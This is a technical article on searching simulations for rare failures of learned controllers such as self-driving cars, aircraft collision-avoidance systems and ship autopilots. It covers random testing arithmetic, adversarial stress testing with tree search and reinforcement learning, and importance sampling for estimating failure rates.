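# Searching simulations for rare failures of learned controllers: methods and their limitations

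## Learned controllers, simulated runs and the limits of random testing

A learned controller is a program, usually a neural network, that reads a machine's sensors and chooses its next action based on training instead of rules written by an engineer. Researchers have trained such controllers to drive cars, keep humanoid robots upright and steer aircraft away from one another. Developers test them in simulation first because a simulated crash injures nobody and a computer can repeat the same situation thousands of times. But a good controller seldom fails, so it may complete several thousand simulated trips safely and still have a fault that appears in its first months of service. A family of methods from statistics, aviation safety and machine learning searches simulations for such faults deliberately, instead of waiting for them to appear by chance.

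### A car at a pedestrian crossing

A neural network controller drives a simulated car towards a pedestrian crossing. The tester sets the car's speed at sixty metres from the crossing, where a pedestrian stands, how fast she walks, when she steps off the kerb and how bright the daylight is. A full set of these values is a scenario, x, and one complete simulation of the controller in that scenario is a run. The natural distribution, p(x), gives the probability of each scenario in actual use. That probability is high for an adult who waits at the kerb at noon and very low for a child who runs out from behind a van at dusk. Crossings are an established test case. *Algorithms for black-box safety validation* (Corso, 2021) used one to test a driving policy, although that policy followed hand-written rules.

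A scenario can take many more than five numbers to describe. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) defines x as a sequence of disturbances, one per time step, so the pedestrian may hesitate, turn back or speed up at any moment. The number of possible sequences grows exponentially with the length of the run.

The natural distribution p(x) can come from recorded data or expert judgement. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck by simulating errors in its estimate of where a neighbouring vehicle was. They set p(x) to the largest errors that a safety specification would allow, rather than measuring a real sensor. A sensor that meets the specification should then do no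 worse than the simulated one. However, a failure rate computed under this worst-case p(x) is no longer the rate to expect on the road.

A failure also needs a precise definition, because people will disagree about whether a car behaved correctly. O'Kelly and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, give the example of a car that runs a red light to escape an out-of-control truck behind it, with no further consequences. They therefore measure a continuous quantity, the smallest time to collision during the run, and count a failure when it drops below a threshold. At the crossing, the quantity could be the smallest gap between bumper and pedestrian, with a failure threshold of zero for a collision or half a metre for a stricter standard. A collision is not always the controller's fault. In one set of 300 runs, Warner and colleagues recorded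 nine collisions, and in four of them the truck's brakes could not have prevented the impact whatever the planner did.

### What the tester controls and what the tester sees

Two runs of the same scenario can end differently. The simulator may add random flicker to the camera image, and the controller itself may pick its actions partly at random. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, keep the two kinds of chance apart. The tester chooses x. Everything random that the tester can neither set nor observe goes into a second variable, Z. The outcome is c(x, Z), which equals 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Each scenario then has its own probability of failure,

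f(x) = Pr[c(x, Z) = 1],

and the failure rate of the controller as a whole is the average of f(x) over the natural distribution,

P = E[c(X, Z)], with X drawn from p(x).

A single safe run at the crossing is therefore weak evidence even about that one scenario. If f(x) is 0.2, four runs in five will pass. The tester partly decides which variables belong to x and which to Z. Sensor noise belongs to Z if the simulator generates it unseen, but Warner and colleagues moved it into x, which let them search over it.

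Most of the methods need only black-box access, meaning that the tester submits a scenario, the simulator runs it, and the tester sees the result. Corso and colleagues define a system as a black box if its internal model is unknown or too complex to reason about explicitly. Learned controllers usually meet the second condition. Engineers can prove properties of a small neural network from its weights, but the proof techniques do not scale to networks with millions or billions of weights, so a large controller is in practice a black box even when the tester has its weights. Access can be even more limited. An overview from the Stanford AI Lab describes a search for failures of an aircraft collision-avoidance system in which the testers could not read the simulator's state and controlled the simulator only through the seed of its random number generator. Sampling can find failures but, unlike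 a successful proof, cannot establish that none exist.

### Three tasks

Corso and colleagues distinguish three goals a tester may have. The formulas are simplest when the outcome depends on x alone, so that c(x) is either 0 or 1.

1. Find any failure, a task known as falsification: find some x with c(x) = 1.
2. Find the most likely failure: among all x with c(x) = 1, find the one with the largest p(x).
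3. Estimate the failure probability: compute P = E[c(X)].

Invented numbers for the crossing show how far apart the answers can be. Suppose the controller fails in three kinds of case. It hits a sprinter in night fog, a single scenario with a probability of one in a billion. It hits a pedestrian who stops halfway and turns back, also a single scenario, with a probability of two in a million. It hits people under dark umbrellas in the rain in 800 combinations of walking speed and starting point, each with a probability of one in 100 million.

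Finding the sprinter completes the first task, though almost nobody will ever encounter that failure. Finding the pedestrian who turns back completes the second. The third requires adding up the probabilities of all the failures: two in a million for the turning pedestrian, eight in a million for the umbrellas and a negligible amount for the sprinter, for a total of 1 in 100,000. Repairing only the most likely failure would remove a fifth of the risk. The other four fifths comes from the umbrella scenarios, each of which is 200 times less likely than the turning pedestrian.

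The gap widens when a scenario's outcome depends partly on chance. Uesato and colleagues point out that the quickest way to obtain one failure is to run the scenario with the highest failure probability, f(x), repeatedly. This ignores p(x), the probability that the scenario occurs, so the resulting failures contain no information about how often the controller would fail in traffic. The most likely failing scenario is then the one that maximises p(x)f(x).

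*Algorithms for Validation* (Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, 2026) is a general textbook on these tasks. It puts falsification and probability estimation into one mathematical framework, then covers formal methods and the monitoring of systems in operation. A JuliaCon talk based on the book, *Algorithms for Validation of Dynamical Systems* (2025), applies the same tools to two aircraft on a collision course, where a run of unlucky observation errors misleads the controller. The book's eBook edition has a release date of November 2026, but the text is older, since the talk's abstract from July 2025 already points to a free PDF.

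### The arithmetic of random testing

The simplest test, called Monte Carlo testing, draws scenarios at random from p(x), runs each one and counts the failures. It gives an unbiased estimate of the failure rate and is easy to spread over many computers. For a controller that fails once in 20 runs, it is enough.

A controller's failure rate P can be too high to ignore even at 1 in 100,000. In the model of road junctions in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025), a car whose driving policy fails at a rate of 10⁻⁵ in hazardous situations has a more than 3% chance of an accident within 9,100 hours of operation.

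How many random runs does it take to see one failure? A single run passes with probability 1 − P, so N independent runs all pass with probability (1 − P)^N. For a 95% chance of at least one failure, this must come down to 0.05:

(1 − P)^N = 0.05, so N = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − P).

For small P, ln(1 − P) ≈ −P, and ln 0.05 ≈ −3, so N ≈ 3/P. For this controller, that is about 300,000 runs.

Measuring the rate takes far more. If K of the N runs fail, the natural estimate of P is K/N. Its variance is P(1 − P)/N. Dividing the standard deviation by P gives the relative error,

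√((1 − P)/(NP)) ≈ 1/√(NP).

NP is the expected number of failures. A relative error of 10% therefore needs 100 failures, or 10 million runs at a failure rate of 1 in 100,000. That 10% is only one standard deviation. Estimating the failure rate to within 10% with 95% confidence needs about 384 failures, or 38 million runs.

| Random runs | Expected failures | Chance of seeing at least one | Relative error of the estimate |
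|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% | 316% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 63% | 100% |
| 300,000 | 3 | 95% | 58% |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 99.995% | 32% |
| 10,000,000 | 100 | practically certain | 10% |

Random testing wastes almost all of its simulation budget on runs in which nothing goes wrong. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* illustrates this with one car following another. At most speeds and distances the following car is in no danger, and sudden braking by the lead car causes a collision only near the edge of safe operation.

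Whether these numbers are prohibitive depends on the price of a run. Warner and colleagues needed a little over 26 hours for 2,000 random runs, about 47 seconds each, on a cloud machine that cost $1.20 an hour. At that rate, 300,000 runs would take one machine 164 days and cost roughly $4,700, and 10 million would take 15 machine-years and cost about $157,000. A company with many machines can pay that, but it has to pay again for every new version of the controller, and the cost grows in proportion to 1/P. At a failure rate of 1 in 100 million, the 10% estimate alone would cost $157 million. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, put the human record at about one fatality in 100 million miles, so the target for cars lies in that region.

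### What a clean test shows

The calculation above can also be reversed to bound the failure rate when all N runs pass. If the true rate were higher than 3/N, the chance of seeing no failures would be less than 5%, so the tester can state with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 3/N. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 2,000 random runs of the truck planner produced no collisions, which is consistent with a failure rate as high as 1 in 667, and guided searches then found collisions.

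A controller that fails once in N runs on average still has a 37% chance of completing N runs without a failure, so a clean test does not show that the failure rate is below 1/N. The 95% confidence in the 3/N upper bound also no longer applies if a team tests several versions of a controller and ships one because it had no failures. If twenty versions each have a true failure rate of 3/N, the team should expect one of them to pass N runs without a failure.

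The bound also holds only for the distribution and simulator used in the test. If pedestrians near a school behave differently from those in p(x), or if the simulated camera images never include glare, a million runs without a failure don't establish how often the controller would fail in those conditions. A test that finds no failures also doesn't help engineers identify what to repair.

A guided search that finds no failures gives even weaker evidence of safety than random testing with the same result. The rule of three assumes that the runs are independent draws from p(x), and guided search violates that assumption by design. The Stanford AI Lab overview lists as an open question how confident anyone can be that a system is safe when a search has found no failure.

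### The curse of rarity

Better training lowers a controller's failure rate, but it makes the remaining failures harder to find and learn from. A controller that fails once in 100 runs produces about 3,000 failures in 300,000 runs. One that is a thousand times safer produces about three, which is too few to infer which regions of the scenario space are dangerous. Uesato and colleagues encountered this problem with a simulated humanoid that fell about once in 110,000 runs after training for roughly 300,000 runs.

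Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, gave the problem its name and a theorem. A neural network learns by following a gradient, the direction in which a small change to its weights would improve the average result. Training estimates that gradient by averaging over a batch of samples. Liu and Feng divide the samples into ordinary ones and rare, safety-critical ones, and suppose that the ordinary samples contribute nothing to the gradient on average. Each still contributes random scatter. If the critical samples make up a share ρ of the total, then

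variance with all samples ≥ (1/ρ) × variance with the ordinary samples set to zero.

If one sample in a million is critical, the noise from uneventful driving multiplies the variance by a million. Liu and Feng correctly describe this growth as exponential in the rarity, because they define rarity as the logarithm of 1/ρ, where ρ is the probability of a critical sample. The variance therefore grows in proportion to 1/ρ.

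The factor of 1/ρ depends on the assumption that the typical size of a sample's gradient is unrelated to whether the sample is critical. Liu and Feng defend this mainly for the start of training, when the weights are still random. Later, a crash with a heavy penalty probably produces a larger gradient than a quiet stretch of road, which would make the true factor smaller but leave the direction of the effect unchanged. Discarding the ordinary samples also solves only part of the problem, because it removes noise without adding critical samples to the batch. If one sample in a million is critical, a batch of 1,000 will nearly always contain none.

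The most useful part of the argument for a tester is that the critical set should include near misses, in which the car avoided a crash. In the 2022 version, Liu and Feng argue that crashes alone are too few and too one-sided. Near misses are far more common. At the crossing, random testing counts a run in which the car stops 20 centimetres short of the pedestrian as a pass, but that run indicates where a collision may be found.

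Human guesses about which scenarios are dangerous cannot replace that kind of evidence. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), a comparison of eight autopilots, found that all four learned ones also failed in cases that were not among the most critical, at rates of 1.7% to 7.3% in one or two types of scenario. Testers also cannot try every scenario, because ten values for each of the crossing's five settings already make 100,000 scenarios, and ten values for each of 50 time steps make 10⁵⁰.

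### The common loop

The search methods share one cycle. The tester proposes a batch of scenarios, runs the controller in them, and scores each run by how close it came to failure. The tester then uses the runs that came closest to propose the next batch. At the crossing, the first batch might be 1,000 draws from p(x) with no collision among them. The 50 runs with the narrowest gaps might all involve a pedestrian who steps out late in poor light, and the second batch would contain many more scenarios like those. The cycle repeats until a failure appears, the estimate settles or the budget runs out. In some methods, a trained model predicts the score before the run, so the tester simulates only the scenarios that look most likely to fail.

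## Adversarial search guided by a score

A search that learns from near misses needs a score that ranks safe runs by how close they came to failure. Researchers call such a search adversarial because it adjusts the pedestrian's movements, the surrounding traffic or the sensor noise to make the controller fail. The choice of score largely determines which failures the search finds.

### Distances and robustness values

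The simplest score at the crossing is the smallest gap between bumper and pedestrian. It ignores speed, so a car that creeps past one metre away scores the same as one that passes equally close at 50 kilometres an hour. Time to collision, the gap divided by the speed at which it is closing, distinguishes the two cases. A car 12 metres away and closing at 8 metres per second has a time to collision of 1.5 seconds.

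Ships and aircraft rarely approach each other along a single line, so the calculation uses vectors. Let r be the position of one ship relative to another, and v its relative velocity. If both hold their course and speed, they are closest after a time

t = −(r · v) / (v · v),

at a distance of |r + vt|. A vessel 3,000 metres ahead and 400 metres to one side, approaching straight down that offset track at 10 metres per second, will pass after 300 seconds at a distance of 400 metres. Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026), in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, tested a ship's collision-avoidance system that uses both figures to decide which nearby vessel is a threat.

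Many requirements involve more than distance. A tester might require that whenever the pedestrian is within 10 metres, the car drives slower than 5 metres per second. Temporal logic is a formal notation for requirements of this kind, with operators such as "always" and "eventually". Its robustness value replaces the verdict of pass or fail with a margin, built up from simple rules:

- "Speed below 5" has the value 5 minus the speed.
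- "Not" reverses the sign.
- "And" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger.
- "Always" takes the smallest value over the run, and "eventually" takes the largest.

A positive result means that the run met the requirement, and a negative one means that it broke it. "If A, then B" is the same as "not A, or B", so its value is the larger of −A and B. For a three-second approach to the crossing, the calculation looks like this:

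| Second | Distance (m) | Speed (m/s) | "Not within 10 m" | "Speed below 5" | Larger value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 8 | 4 | −3 | 4 |
| 2 | 8 | 4.2 | −2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 5 | 2 | −5 | 3 | 3 |

The requirement must always hold, so the robustness of the run is the smallest number in the last column, 0.8. If the car had still been travelling at 5.3 metres per second at second 2, the value in that row would have been −0.3 and the run would have failed. A search that minimises robustness therefore moves towards scenarios in which the car brakes late.

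The table also mixes metres with metres per second, so rescaling either one can change which moment counts as the worst. Because "always" scores a run only by its worst moment, making another moment more dangerous doesn't change the score unless that moment becomes the worst.

### Why pass or fail is not enough

If the tester records only pass or fail, a first batch without a failure gives the search no way to rank the scenarios, and the next batch can be no better than another random draw. A score such as the gap ranks those runs, so the search can concentrate on the near misses.

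Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2020) call this quantity the miss distance in *Adaptive Stress Testing* and find that a suitable one can greatly speed up a search. If none is available, their method gives every safe run the same large penalty, so the score, like a pass/fail result, doesn't show which safe runs came closest to failing.

A distance score can also misrepresent how close a simulation came to failure. Lee and colleagues searched for near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same moment. They used the straight-line distance between the aircraft at their closest point as the score. An aircraft 110 feet directly above another scores 110, while two aircraft at the same height and 510 feet apart score 510. Both pairs are ten feet from a failure, but the score steers the search strongly toward the first.

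### Searching over fixed parameters

General-purpose optimisers can do the search when a few numbers describe the whole scenario, as the five settings do for the crossing. An evolutionary search, for example, might start with a population of 50 random scenarios, run the controller in each and keep the ten with the smallest gaps. It then makes 50 new scenarios by combining settings from two survivors, such as the walking speed of one and the daylight of the other, and adding small random changes. The method can be used without knowing how the simulator works, and each population can be run in parallel, but the search may take thousands of runs.

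Bayesian optimisation suits simulators in which each run is expensive. It fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to the runs completed so far. For any untried scenario x, the model gives a predicted gap μ(x) and an uncertainty σ(x), which grows with distance from the scenarios already run. A common rule is to run next the scenario with the smallest value of

μ(x) − κσ(x),

where κ sets how much the search favours the unknown. With κ = 2, a scenario with a predicted gap of 1.0 ± 0.1 metres gets 0.8, and one with 1.6 ± 0.6 metres gets 0.4. The search tries the second, because its true gap could be much smaller than predicted. The approach becomes unreliable as the number of parameters grows, since the model then needs far more runs before its predictions mean anything.

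Neither optimiser accounts for the natural distribution unless the tester adds it to the score. In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020) criticise Bayesian optimisation and simulated annealing, another general-purpose optimiser, for producing a failing input with no estimate of how likely it is.

### Searching over a sequence

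The search has to set more numbers if the pedestrian can change her movement at every time step. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2019) uses a crossing model in which the search sets six numbers at each of up to 50 time steps, or up to 300 in all. An ordinary optimiser can work on 300 numbers, but it treats them as an unordered list. The pedestrian's movement at step 10 affects the rest of the simulation only through where she and the car are at step 11. A method that uses this order can keep a promising set of early steps and try many different continuations.

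One such method grows a tree of simulator states by repeatedly picking a random target state and extending the nearest branch towards it. Lee and colleagues point out that this method needs a sensible measure of distance between states, which is hard to define when a state mixes positions, speeds and software settings. They add that it also needs direct access to those states, which many simulators do not provide.

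### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing treats the search as a reinforcement-learning problem, formalized as a Markov decision process. The learner is an adversary that controls the disturbances, while the controller under test stays fixed and is part of the adversary's environment. At time t, the simulation, including the controller, is in state s_t. The adversary chooses a disturbance x_t, such as a change in a pedestrian's speed or an error in a sensor reading. The simulator then computes the next state, and the adversary receives a reward.

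The goal is the most likely failure, the second of the three tasks described earlier. If E is the set of failure states, the adversary looks for the disturbances that maximise

p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × … , subject to the run ending in E.

The reward expresses this goal in three parts:

- R_E, a constant of zero or more, if the run ends in a failure;
- −d, where d is the miss distance, if the run ends without one;
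- log p(x_t | s_t) at every earlier step.

Taking logarithms turns the product of probabilities into a sum, which is the form of objective that reinforcement learning maximises. Since log p is lower for unlikely disturbances, the adversary receives less reward for choosing them.

With poorly chosen weights, the adversary can learn to avoid failures. Suppose the best failing run has a total log-probability of −40, and an ordinary safe run has −5 and misses by 20 metres. With R_E = 0 and d in metres, the safe run scores higher, at −25 against −40. Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, prevented this by subtracting 10,000 from a safe run's score, plus 1,000 for every metre by which it missed. The safe run in this example would then score −30,005, far below the failing run.

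Their version also replaced log p with −log(1 + M), where M is the Mahalanobis distance, roughly the number of standard deviations between a disturbance and the expected one. Their pedestrian model uses a Gaussian distribution, whose log-density falls with M²/2, so one lurch of six standard deviations lowers the score by 18, while six deviations of one standard deviation each lower it by 3 in total. With the substitute, the lurch lowers the score by 1.9 and the six small deviations lower it by 4.2. The search therefore favors a single violent movement over several small ones, even though the pedestrian model rates the violent movement as far less likely.

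Once the adversary reaches a failure, the basic reward favors likelier failures but not more severe ones. Moss and colleagues added severity to the reward when they tested the component of an aircraft's flight computer that turns a list of waypoints into a flight path. They used log p − d as the score and multiplied it by 100 whenever a failure occurred. This rewards failures only if the score is positive at that point; if it is negative, a failure scores 100 times worse than a near miss.

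### Tree search and deep reinforcement learning

Lee and colleagues solved the decision process with Monte Carlo tree search, a method better known from game-playing programs. Their simulator did not expose its internal state, so at each step the adversary chose a seed for the random number generator instead of a disturbance. The same seeds always reproduce the same run, so the search can return to any earlier moment by replaying the seeds that led to it. The simulator still has to report how likely each disturbance was.

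Each simulation passes through the tree of seeds tried so far. At a point that the search has visited N times, it adds a new random seed if it has tried fewer than kN^α there. With the settings of the aircraft study, k = 0.5 and α = 0.85, a point with 100 visits has about 25 seeds. Otherwise the search follows the existing seed with the highest value of

Q + c √(log N / n),

where Q is the average total reward after that seed, n is the number of times the search has tried it, and c sets how strongly the search favours neglected seeds. On reaching a point outside the tree, it adds that point, finishes the run with random seeds and updates the averages along the path. It also stores the best complete run, since a failure may turn up in the random part.

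A search over random seeds cannot take a good disturbance and make it slightly smaller, because even neighbouring seeds, such as 41 and 42, produce unrelated disturbances. Deep reinforcement learning allows such small adjustments. Koren and colleagues trained a neural network that takes the positions and speeds of the car and the pedestrians as input and outputs the mean of a Gaussian distribution, from which the simulator draws the next disturbance. Training adjusts the network's weights so that disturbances that scored higher than expected become more likely.

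That first network needed the simulator's state and worked for only one starting position. Koren and Kochenderfer replaced it with a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step and needs only the starting conditions and its own previous disturbance. A single network could cover every start in which the car is 26 to 44 metres away and travelling at 8 to 14 metres per second, and the pedestrian is walking at up to 2 metres per second.

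### The aircraft study

Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an approaching aircraft and tells them to climb or descend. The US Federal Aviation Administration supplied the prototypes as compiled software. Engineers had optimised the system's logic offline, but it was not a neural network.

Each search began with two aircraft on courses drawn from a statistical model of US radar records. The adversary controlled how the pilots flew for up to 50 one-second steps. When ACAS X gave an instruction, the pilots followed it perfectly in the vertical direction, but only after five seconds, or three for a follow-up instruction. The sensors had no noise.

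With 2,000 simulations per search, the adversary found a near mid-air collision from 18 of 100 starting positions. Random sampling with the same computing time found none. It is unknown whether the search missed failures from the other 82 positions or whether none were reachable. With three aircraft and 1,000 simulations per search, the adversary found failures from 25 of 100 starting positions.

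Several of the failures depended on the pilots' delay in responding. ACAS X issued a climb instruction to the higher of two aircraft, but they crossed in altitude before the pilot reacted, so the climb began from below the other aircraft. The three-aircraft searches exposed a fault in how the software coordinates manoeuvres. It decides which aircraft climbs and which descends in pairs, and in rare cases all three aircraft received conflicting messages and flew towards each other at the same vertical rate. The developers already knew of this fault and were working on it, which is some evidence that the search finds real faults.

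The team also searched for cases in which ACAS X failed and its predecessor, TCAS, did not. They ran both systems on the same seeds and rewarded the adversary for a failure of one and a safe outcome for the other. They kept the ten best runs from each of 2,700 starts and found 28 in which only ACAS X failed. With the roles reversed, they found 39 in which only TCAS failed. Runs from the same start can be nearly identical, so the number of starts that led to these failures is a better comparison. It was 10 for ACAS X and 22 for TCAS, which favours ACAS X more clearly.

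### The pedestrian study

Koren and colleagues sent a simulated car towards a crossing at 25 miles per hour. The car followed a standard traffic model, modified to keep a safe distance from the nearest pedestrian in the road and ignore anyone still on the pavement. The adversary set each pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and speed. A reward closer to zero means smaller disturbances.

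| Pedestrians at the start | Tree search: simulator steps | Tree search: reward | Deep learning: simulator steps | Deep learning: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, 2 m from the lane's centre | 491 million | −131 | 0.8 million | −62 |
| One, 4 m from the lane's centre | 1.85 million | −38 | 0.8 million | −1.7 |
| Two, on opposite sides | 1.61 billion | −161 | 1 million | −52 |

Both solvers found collisions in every set-up, but deep learning found them with smaller disturbances. Part of the difference came from sensor noise, which tree search could not reduce to zero. With that noise removed, the tree-search rewards improved to −71, −15 and −104 but were still lower than those for deep learning.

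Deep learning's advantage over tree search in the number of steps needed is less clear than it looks. Koren and colleagues reported that deep learning needed under 1% of the steps that tree search did, but the figure was 43% in the set-up with the pedestrian four metres away. They had also multiplied the average tree-search count by 100 to allow for the repeated searches needed for confidence in the result. In the four-metre set-up, a single tree search reached its first collision after about 18,500 steps, far sooner than deep learning finished training. In the other two set-ups, a single search needed roughly 5 million and 16 million steps, so deep learning still had an advantage, but a much smaller one. Replications of other reinforcement-learning testers have not always found them better than random search.

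Only one of the three collisions helped to improve the car. In the scenario with one pedestrian two metres away, and in the one with two pedestrians, the adversary made someone walk into the vehicle. When the pedestrian was four metres away, she kept walking, and the car failed to react because she had not yet stepped off the kerb. Making the car monitor the pavement would fix this failure.

### Blame, variety and a cheaper start

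The adversary produced useless collisions because the tester had counted every collision as a failure. Koren and colleagues propose to count only those for which the car is responsible, which requires a formal rule of responsibility. Reward augmentation puts such a rule into the score:

R′ = R + λ₁B + λ₂V.

Here B measures how badly the car broke a rule of safe driving, such as a minimum following distance, and V measures how much the run differs from failures already found. Researchers choose the weights λ₁ and λ₂ by trial and error. If λ₁ is too large, the adversary causes minor violations but never a collision.

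A more direct approach is to work out whether anyone could have avoided the crash. Chen, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *FREA*, define a function h that is positive when the tested car is dangerously close to another vehicle. For each state s they estimate

V*(s) = the smallest value, over all driving policies, of the largest h in the rest of the run.

If V*(s) is zero or less, some way of driving would still keep the car safe. The adversary earns its reward only while this holds. Once V*(s) rises above zero, training pushes the adversary to reduce the danger instead. An adversary trained this way produces near misses and far fewer situations where a crash is unavoidable. The method is limited by the accuracy of V*, a neural network trained on recorded driving from several controllers. Where those recordings contain no good escape manoeuvre, V* may label an avoidable crash as unavoidable and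 steer the search away from a real fault.

A detailed simulator that renders camera images may be far too slow to run for millions of steps, so the backward algorithm starts from a failure found in a faster, simpler simulator. Suppose the failing run lasts 50 steps. The adversary first trains in the detailed simulator from step 45, where the collision is close and easy to reach. Once it succeeds, it starts from step 40, then step 35, and so on back to the beginning, adjusting the disturbances where the two simulators behave differently. The method requires a detailed simulator that can start in the middle of a run. It also misses failures that the simpler simulator cannot produce, such as those caused by faults in image recognition if that simulator has no images.

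### Recent adversaries

Current work gives the tester more control over how hostile the traffic is. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Adversarial Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Adjustable Confrontation Intensity*, train one surrounding vehicle with the reward

sin(α) × (interference with the tested car) + cos(α) × (its own progress),

plus penalties for collisions and for breaking traffic norms. At α = 0 the vehicle just drives efficiently, and at α = π/2 it only obstructs. The network reads α as an input, so one trained adversary covers the whole range of difficulty.

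Diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into realistic traffic through many small denoising steps, offer a way to control a whole scene. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation as Evolution*, add a steering force u_t to each step, which pushes a few chosen vehicles towards a collision with the tested car. The search then minimises a measure of safety plus λ times the penalty

E[ ∫ ½ ‖u_t / g(t)‖² dt ],

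where g(t) is the amount of randomness at that step. This integral equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between steered and natural traffic, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. With no steering it is zero, and a larger λ keeps the traffic closer to natural behaviour.

On scenes from nuScenes, a public set of driving recordings, the method produced collisions in 60.3% of runs, compared with 51.3% for the strongest earlier method. It also scored higher for realism, at 0.74 against 0.61. The method with the highest realism score, 0.80, caused collisions in only 1.2% of runs. On a second set of recordings, nuPlan, the collision rate was 78.6%, against 57.1% for the only other method tested.

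The penalty does not count all of the distortion. Its formula covers only the steering force, but the method also blends in a rough sketch of the intended collision partway through denoising. The realism score compares overall statistics of motion, so a few absurd manoeuvres hardly affect it. When the researchers removed the terms that enforce physical limits and traffic rules, collisions rose from 51% to 88% and runs in which a vehicle left the road rose from 0.1% to 1.4%, but the score fell only from 0.75 to 0.73.

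This study is also one of the few here to include a partly learned controller. At the same intensity, the adversary made it crash in 26% of runs, compared with 51% for each of two rule-based controllers. But its average impact speed was 19.7 metres per second, compared with about 2 for the rule-based controllers.

Sitorus and colleagues trained an adversary to steer two ships towards a third. The adversary picked a new waypoint for a ship only when that ship reached its previous one, at most five times per ship and never more than 30 degrees off the current leg. These limits ruled out the constant swerving of earlier maritime adversaries. The third ship, which was the one under test, could respond to only one threat at a time, a weakness the researchers knew about in advance.

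The adversary caused a collision in 68 of the 100 traffic situations it had trained on. In some of the others, the two ships were too slow or too far away to reach their target. The study compared three learning algorithms but had no random baseline, so it does not show how much the search contributed. When the researchers changed the tested ship's evasive turn from starboard to port, the same adversary caused only 19 collisions. After another 10 million training steps with both versions of the ship, the number rose to 55. An adversary that finds few failures after a software update may therefore just be out of date. Training one took about five days on 64 processor cores.

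### The realism objection

A sufficiently hostile environment can defeat any controller. An oncoming car that swerves across the road at the last moment will hit even a perfect driver, and a list of such crashes doesn't help an engineer. Critics conclude that adversarial search measures the adversary's power rather than the controller's quality.

The methods above address this problem by penalizing unlikely disturbances and unnatural traffic, and by testing whether the crash was avoidable. These measures help but do not fully solve it. Lee and colleagues used both a log-probability term and a model fitted to radar data, yet still judged many of the failures they found to be extremely rare in practice. In some, a pilot in level flight suddenly dived or climbed toward an aircraft that was about to pass. Real pilots receive a traffic alert well before that point, and the simulator did not model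 the alert's effect.

A strange failure can still be useful if it exposes a fault that ordinary conditions could also trigger. The conflicting messages among three aircraft came from an artificial set-up in which all three flew towards one point, but the fault was in the software. The tester therefore has to examine the cause of each failure. Lee and colleagues sorted their failures by hand.

### Other limits

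Adversarial search tends to find one failure and then search for likelier versions of it, because only those earn more reward after the first success. Restarting from many initial positions and including the variety term V both help, and some methods are designed specifically to find different failures.

The search's estimate of the most likely failure also depends on how accurate the disturbance model is. Suppose a collision occurs only if the pedestrian lurches sideways once, six standard deviations from her normal movement. If the tester doubles the assumed standard deviation, the same lurch is three standard deviations out, and its probability density rises by a factor of about 365,000. Such a change could move a failure from near the bottom of the likelihood ranking to the top. Fitting the model to recorded behaviour reduces this problem, although recordings contain few examples of extreme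 behaviour. A tester can also repeat the search under several plausible models and prioritize the failures that rank high in all of them.

Finally, the search doesn't estimate the failure rate. The adversary found near-collisions from 18% of its starting positions, a share that would rise with more computing time. In 75 million randomly simulated encounters, a later ACAS X prototype had near-collisions in 0.04%. But the failures found by the search show where the dangerous scenarios lie, so a tester can build a proposal distribution q(x) around them, draw new scenarios from it and estimate the failure rate with importance weights.

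## Importance sampling and the estimation of failure rates

Importance sampling draws scenarios from a distribution in which failures are common, then weights each failure by the ratio of its probability in normal operation to its probability under the sampling distribution. Physicists used early forms of the method in the 1940s to estimate how many particles would pass through a shield. In controller testing, the estimated failure rate is reliable only if the search has found every region of the scenario space that contributes much to the true rate.

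### The estimator

The tester draws N scenarios from a proposal distribution q(x) instead of the natural distribution p(x). Multiplying and dividing by q(x) leaves the failure rate unchanged:

P = ∫ c(x) p(x) dx = ∫ c(x) [p(x)/q(x)] q(x) dx.

The last expression is an average over scenarios drawn from q. The ratio w(x) = p(x)/q(x) is the importance weight, and the estimate of P is

(1/N) × the sum of w(xᵢ)c(xᵢ) over all N runs.

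Each failure adds its weight to the sum, while safe runs add zero. The pedestrian who stops halfway over the crossing and turns back had a natural probability of two in a million. If the proposal draws her once in 100 runs, her weight is 0.000002/0.01 = 0.0002. A test of 1,000 runs then contains about ten of these collisions, and their weights add up to about 0.002. Dividing by 1,000 recovers the natural probability of two in a million.

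The estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average over many repetitions of the test, if q(x) > 0 wherever c(x)p(x) > 0. The proposal need not cover safe scenarios, but it must be able to draw every scenario in which the controller can fail. If it never draws the dark umbrellas in the rain, the estimate leaves out their contribution of eight in a million to the failure rate, however many runs the tester makes.

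### The ideal proposal

The variance of the estimate is

(1/N) × (E[c(X)w(X)²] − P²), with X drawn from q(x).

It falls to zero for the proposal

q*(x) = c(x)p(x)/P,

which is the natural distribution restricted to failures and rescaled so that its probabilities add up to one. Every draw from q* fails, and every weight equals P, so a single run would give the exact failure rate.

Testers can't write down q* in advance because its formula contains P, which they are trying to estimate. The formula also contains c(x), so they would have to know the outcome of every scenario before running any. Practical methods instead choose a family of distributions that are easy to sample, such as Gaussians, and look for the member closest to q*.

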